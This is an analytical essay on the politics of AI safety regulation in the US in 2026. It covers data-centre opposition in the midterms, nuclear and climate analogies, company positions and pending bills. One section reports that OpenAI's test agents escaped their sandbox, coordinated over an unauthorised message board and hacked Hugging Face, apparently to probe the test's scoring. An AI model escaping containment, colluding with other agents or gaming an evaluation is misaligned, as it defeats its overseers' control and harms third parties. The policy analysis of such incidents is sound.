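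A friendlier description of data centres may matter more. In May 2026 Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the internet used for remote work, education, telehealth and smartphones, then asked whether they favoured building one in their community. Forty-nine percent were in favour and 40 percent against. The survey didn't test a neutral description for comparison, so it can't show how much the friendlier one helped. Buchanan found in focus groups that similar explanations persuaded few people. Participants replied that those services already worked and asked why anyone needed more data centres.

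Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Mills's panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that passed restrictions.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres had risen from 49 to 61 percent since the spring, while views on AI's effects and its regulation had hardly changed, so these votes were not a verdict on AI safety rules. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), published in The Conversation, describes an August survey in which 1,000 Americans were asked to explain their views in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality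 of life and 13 percent distrust of AI or its industry. A family worried about its well water may oppose the same data centre as an AI safety group but have no opinion on audits of new models.

The same researchers argue that the issue helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But political views could also have shaped opinions of data centres, because Trump strongly supported them and people who disliked him may have opposed them for that reason.

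The national result has much simpler explanations. CBS News (2026) found that voters unhappy with the economy backed Democrats, and that most thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran had been wrong. About four in ten voters told the AP poll that they were voting to oppose Trump. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre near them and still voted Republican. A view shared by people on both sides can change an election only when some of them trust one party more to act on it.

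Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, published a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That advantage doesn't show how many votes the issue changed.

Ohio provides better evidence, because some of it comes from the losing side. Well before the election, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Jon Husted had voted for tax breaks for their developers, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, campaigned heavily on the subject. Brown also benefited from the national swing, so a proper test would compare the change in Republican margins between places with a proposed data centre and similar places without one.

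Opposition to data centres influenced politicians before anyone voted. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said his state would be the epicentre of AI development. As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She promised a moratorium on construction and won the election.

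## Which historical patterns fit AI safety advocacy

The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have to decide whether to regulate the most advanced AI models. People on every side of that debate have drawn lessons from nuclear power. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an agency for AI like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares a limit he wants on AI research to a reactor's control rod. Some opponents of AI rules reply that heavy regulation ruined nuclear power.

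### What an argument from analogy needs

Someone who argues from analogy expects a pattern from one case to repeat itself in another. Resemblance alone is a poor reason to expect that. The argument needs three things:

1. The pattern really occurred in the earlier case.
2. There is good evidence of what caused it.
3. The same cause is present in the new case.

American utilities placed their last reactor orders the year before Three Mile Island, so that accident is not a precedent for one accident ending AI development. The Exxon Valdez spill did produce an oil law, which makes it a better precedent for an AI accident producing an AI law. Birkland attributes the oil law to visible damage and to organised groups that were ready to use that damage, so the comparison depends on whether an AI accident would have both.

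A difference between two technologies matters to a historical comparison only if it affects the cause of the pattern being compared. For example, people can copy an AI model but not a reactor. This is a serious objection to a plan that relies on inspecting every site, but it doesn't affect whether a frightening accident will attract reporters.

### Published comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. These are separate analogies, and evidence for one does little to support another. For example, lessons about arms treaties depend on how rival states behave, while lessons about reactor licences depend on companies and their regulators. The Bulletin of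 the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes limits to the nuclear analogy and mentions proposals of both kinds. Altman wanted a domestic regulator, while the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. This answers sceptics who object that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between the two uses, but it gives no reason to think that governments will agree about AI.

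Amodei wants a delay before a newly trained AI model helps build its successor, so that people have time to study the new model. His comparison of this delay to a control rod is more an illustration than a prediction. Engineers can calculate how much a control rod slows a reaction, but nobody has measured how much the delay would slow AI research.

A new group called Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all development of the most advanced AI, modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the campaign has a seven-figure budget. The freeze movement drew about a million people to a rally in New York in 1982. Irreplaceable makes a similar demand, but it would also need support on that scale.

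The comparison with cryptocurrency politics is stronger, because Leading the Future's donors deliberately copied Fairshake's method.

### Does the industry deny the hazard?

Tobacco and oil companies publicly cast doubt on dangers that their own scientists took seriously. Admitting the harm would have threatened their sales and invited lawsuits and regulation.

Several AI developers do the opposite. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, has spoken of "civilization destruction". Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asking for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation".

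One reason is that some founders held these beliefs before they had companies to protect. Warnings can also help a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after losing candidates over it. This is his account of his own company, but it describes an incentive that cigarette makers did not have.

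When an admission could be used against them in court, AI companies behave more like earlier industries. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI acknowledged the breach was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

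Prominent opponents of AI rules rarely deny the hazard outright. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, said in 2025 that loss of control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were exaggerating them without evidence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which sides with him, also quotes him attacking a proposed regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that companies would wait for tests while China won. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had nothing to say about controlling the officials who would control AI.

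Critics have therefore shifted to questioning how severe the danger is, what rules would cost and who should write them, much as happened in climate politics. The length of the queue Sacks describes would depend on how many testers the government hired and whether the law set them a deadline. Le Pogam's question is harder to answer, because an official who can block a model can also favour a company.

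A company can acknowledge a danger and still oppose some remedies. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He uses the rivalry with China to argue against a pause, as Sacks uses it to argue against a regulator. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

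Companies' actions at their own expense are better evidence of what they believe than what they say. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe at least part of what they say, although a company about to go public also gains from looking careful.

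OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the promise. One group, Apollo Research, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can still publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

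### Did the Hugging Face breach change policy?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), they found that more than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

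Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue after it knew agents were misbehaving. The METR assessment covered one week of activity and did not establish when OpenAI knew. Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limits.

The table lists what followed.

| When in 2026 | Response | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 September | Senators from both parties demand answers from OpenAI | Not without a subpoena |
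| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promises to match his pledge on evaluators | No |
| 29 September | The nonprofit sues OpenAI under California's computer-access law | Yes, if it wins |
| End of September | Six companies sign an accord with President Trump | No |
| October | A White House task force tells developers to report incidents | Not under any new law |
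| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | Only by the parties |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its training delay | No |
| Early December | Members of Congress have three bills that would let the government block dangerous models | Only if one becomes law |

The breach attracted attention in Congress. Hawley's letter to OpenAI cited the METR findings, and his subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

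Some of the other responses had several possible causes. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their agents, and that warnings by two researchers had gone viral the same week. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned from Anthropic. An election was also approaching. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's training delay.

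Many of the proposals also predate the breach. In June, a month before it, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said at the time that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) also reported public support for regulation from both parties in June. The breach therefore looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, an opening for proposals that already existed.

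The accord set deadlines and outside checks without a law. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have complied. Trump called the accord morally binding.

The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill's requirement for approval before release as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If that is right, companies have a strong reason to cooperate, but the administration could drop this informal control without a vote.

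Congress had enacted none of the three bills by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stricter state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, was the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was "elusive" because Trump opposed regulation. In December, the Associated Press still found no agreement on the core of a law.

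Nuclear history helps explain the lack of binding rules on AI. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could impose new requirements because Congress had already given it the power. No federal agency has similar authority over AI developers, so senators could ask OpenAI questions but nobody could order it to change its tests. The damage was also hard to see, so television crews had no footage comparable to the oiled birds seen after an oil spill.

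Five months is too short to rule out a larger effect. Congress took 17 months to pass an oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez. But California and New York adopted their AI safety laws in 2025, before the breach, so legislators don't always need an accident to act.

Congress moved faster on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect customers from the cost of powering data centres, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

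### Will AI divide the parties as climate change did?

Republicans and Democrats nearly agreed on whether global warming had begun, but within about a decade they were more than 30 percentage points apart, probably because voters followed their party's leaders.

Opinion on AI did not start out with Democrats more worried. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. By 2025 the parties were almost level, at 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans. In polls from autumn 2026, Democrats were more worried and more likely to want regulation:

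| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, national | Want more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, instead of leaving it to companies | 82% | 61% | 21 points |
| AP-NORC, national | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia | Oppose more data centres | 79% | 47% | 32 points |

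The figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Their questions differ from one another and from Pew's, so the size of the gap cannot be compared directly from one year to the next. Navigator, a polling project that advises progressives, found that overall support for more regulation had risen by six points since December 2025, but this could have happened whether the gap widened or narrowed.

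Most Republicans in both regulation polls wanted more regulation, and in Navigator's poll they were more likely to want it than independents, at 56 percent. Support for AI rules therefore does not yet change steadily from left to right. The parties may divide over data centres first. In the Georgia poll, the same voters answered questions on both subjects, and the gap between the parties was 11 points wider on data centres than on regulation.

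The cause of the partisan divide on climate is partly present for AI. Trump opposes slowing AI down, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Republicans in Congress have taken their cue from him while Democratic leaders have called for a law. But Republican voters are hearing conflicting messages from their own side, because Hawley wants AI companies to pay for damage their systems cause, and other Republicans have joined the new caucus or sponsored safety bills.

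Polls also differ on whether voters already link the issue to a party. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from September 2026, found a significant Democratic lead. Rasmussen's polls often favour Republicans, which makes this result harder to dismiss. If Democrats campaign on AI and Trump vetoes a bill they pass, voters would get the clear party signals they got on climate change.

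### Do splits among companies make room for rules?

California's electric car mandate became stricter after carmakers' united opposition broke up. Companies were also divided over the 2009 climate bill, but it failed. An important difference is that California's air agency already had authority over carmakers and could take advantage of their rivalry, while the climate bill's supporters needed 60 senators. Divisions within industry seem to help a regulator that already has power more than they help campaigners who need a new law.

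AI companies are divided over regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to require independent testing, let officials block unsafe models and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. OpenAI also asks for mandatory testing standards and incident reports, but its president has funded a super PAC network that supports a light federal standard. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

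Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models for research on future models, except for safety work. Lawmakers could cite that rule to argue that a requirement is feasible, as California did with General Motors' electric prototype. Their argument would have the same weakness as California's, because a company that can wait 14 days hasn't shown that it, or a smaller rival, can wait 90.

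A company that slows itself down has good reason to want its rivals slowed too, whether or not it sincerely believes in the danger. Volvo had a similar reason to defend Europe's 2035 deadline for electric cars.

The best evidence that a split within the industry helped comes from California. Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which Newsom signed. The split may have made signing easier, but SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much Anthropic's support mattered.

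### Could successful alarm lead to over-regulation?

According to the nuclear version of this claim, campaigners frightened the public, regulators kept adding rules, reactors became too expensive to build, and society lost a source of clean power. In a comment published by Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, a reader applies this argument to AI and warns against "too much safety too soon". The reader argues that developers can improve safety as systems develop, since nobody can foresee now which measures will work.

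The same history can also support the other side. *Responsible nuclear power*, an online post, mocked Anthropic's safety policy by imagining a nuclear company with equally weak promises. A commenter found the parody confusing because he thought real nuclear power had been harmfully over-regulated.

The pattern is only partly established, because falling demand and other rising costs are enough to explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors. Rules did the most damage when regulators changed them during construction, while utilities were paying interest on unfinished plants. Developers train AI models in months, so they face less of that risk.

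Delay could hurt them in another way. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day wait is about three months:

- If the American lead is 12 months, the wait equals a quarter of it.
- If the lead is six months, it equals half.

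These figures overstate the loss from a single wait, since researchers could keep using older models. But the wait would apply to each new generation, so the delays could add up. Sacks's worry about China is therefore reasonable for a rule like this one.

One reply is that too little regulation can also stop a technology. An article in Just Security warns that a single disaster could become "AI's Chernobyl moment", destroy public trust and stall innovation. American support for reactors was already falling before Three Mile Island, which weakens the nuclear comparison. The argument also holds only if the proposed rules would prevent such a disaster.

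*How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* replies differently, arguing that developers who compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones should accept nuclear standards, and that engineers already have methods for checking the software and hardware involved. The argument is most convincing for AI with a defined job, such as controlling a machine, because a general-purpose model has no single job against which to define a failure.

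Drug development may be a better guide to what AI rules should cover. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* notes that drug regulators control research as well as the finished product. Patients can be hurt in a trial before a drug goes on sale. Similarly, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule limited to released models would not have covered the breach. But Sacks cites drug approval as an example of a process that takes years.

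So far, legislators have more often weakened AI rules than added to them. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one, New York cut its fines, and the European Union postponed most of its requirements for high-risk systems. A worse accident could reverse that trend, especially if officials had to write rules in a hurry.

### The five claims compared

| Claim | Cause in the earlier case | Is the cause present in AI? | Evidence by early December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
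|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry denies the hazard | Admitting harm threatened sales and invited lawsuits | Partly, mainly where companies may be liable | Leading developers affirm severe risk, while opponents dispute its size, the cost of rules and who should regulate | Internal records that contradict what a company says in public |
| An accident transforms policy | Visible harm, organised groups and an institution able to act | Organised groups are present, but the harm was hard to see and there is no federal regulator | Investigations, voluntary promises and stronger bills, but no new federal law | A law that owes its contents or votes to the breach |
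| The issue divides by party | Party leaders took opposite sides and voters followed | Partly, because Republican politicians disagree with each other | Most voters in both parties want more regulation, with gaps of 13 and 21 points | A gap of about 30 points on the same question over several years |
| Splits among firms make room for rules | Rivals gained from different rules, and a regulator could use that | The split is present, but the federal regulator is not | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for binding federal rules | A federal law that some developers help to pass over others' opposition |
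| Alarm leads to costly over-regulation | Changing rules and long delays raised costs, though falling demand also stopped orders | Mostly absent so far | Colorado, New York and the European Union weakened or delayed their rules | Evidence that binding rules cost more than the harm they prevent |
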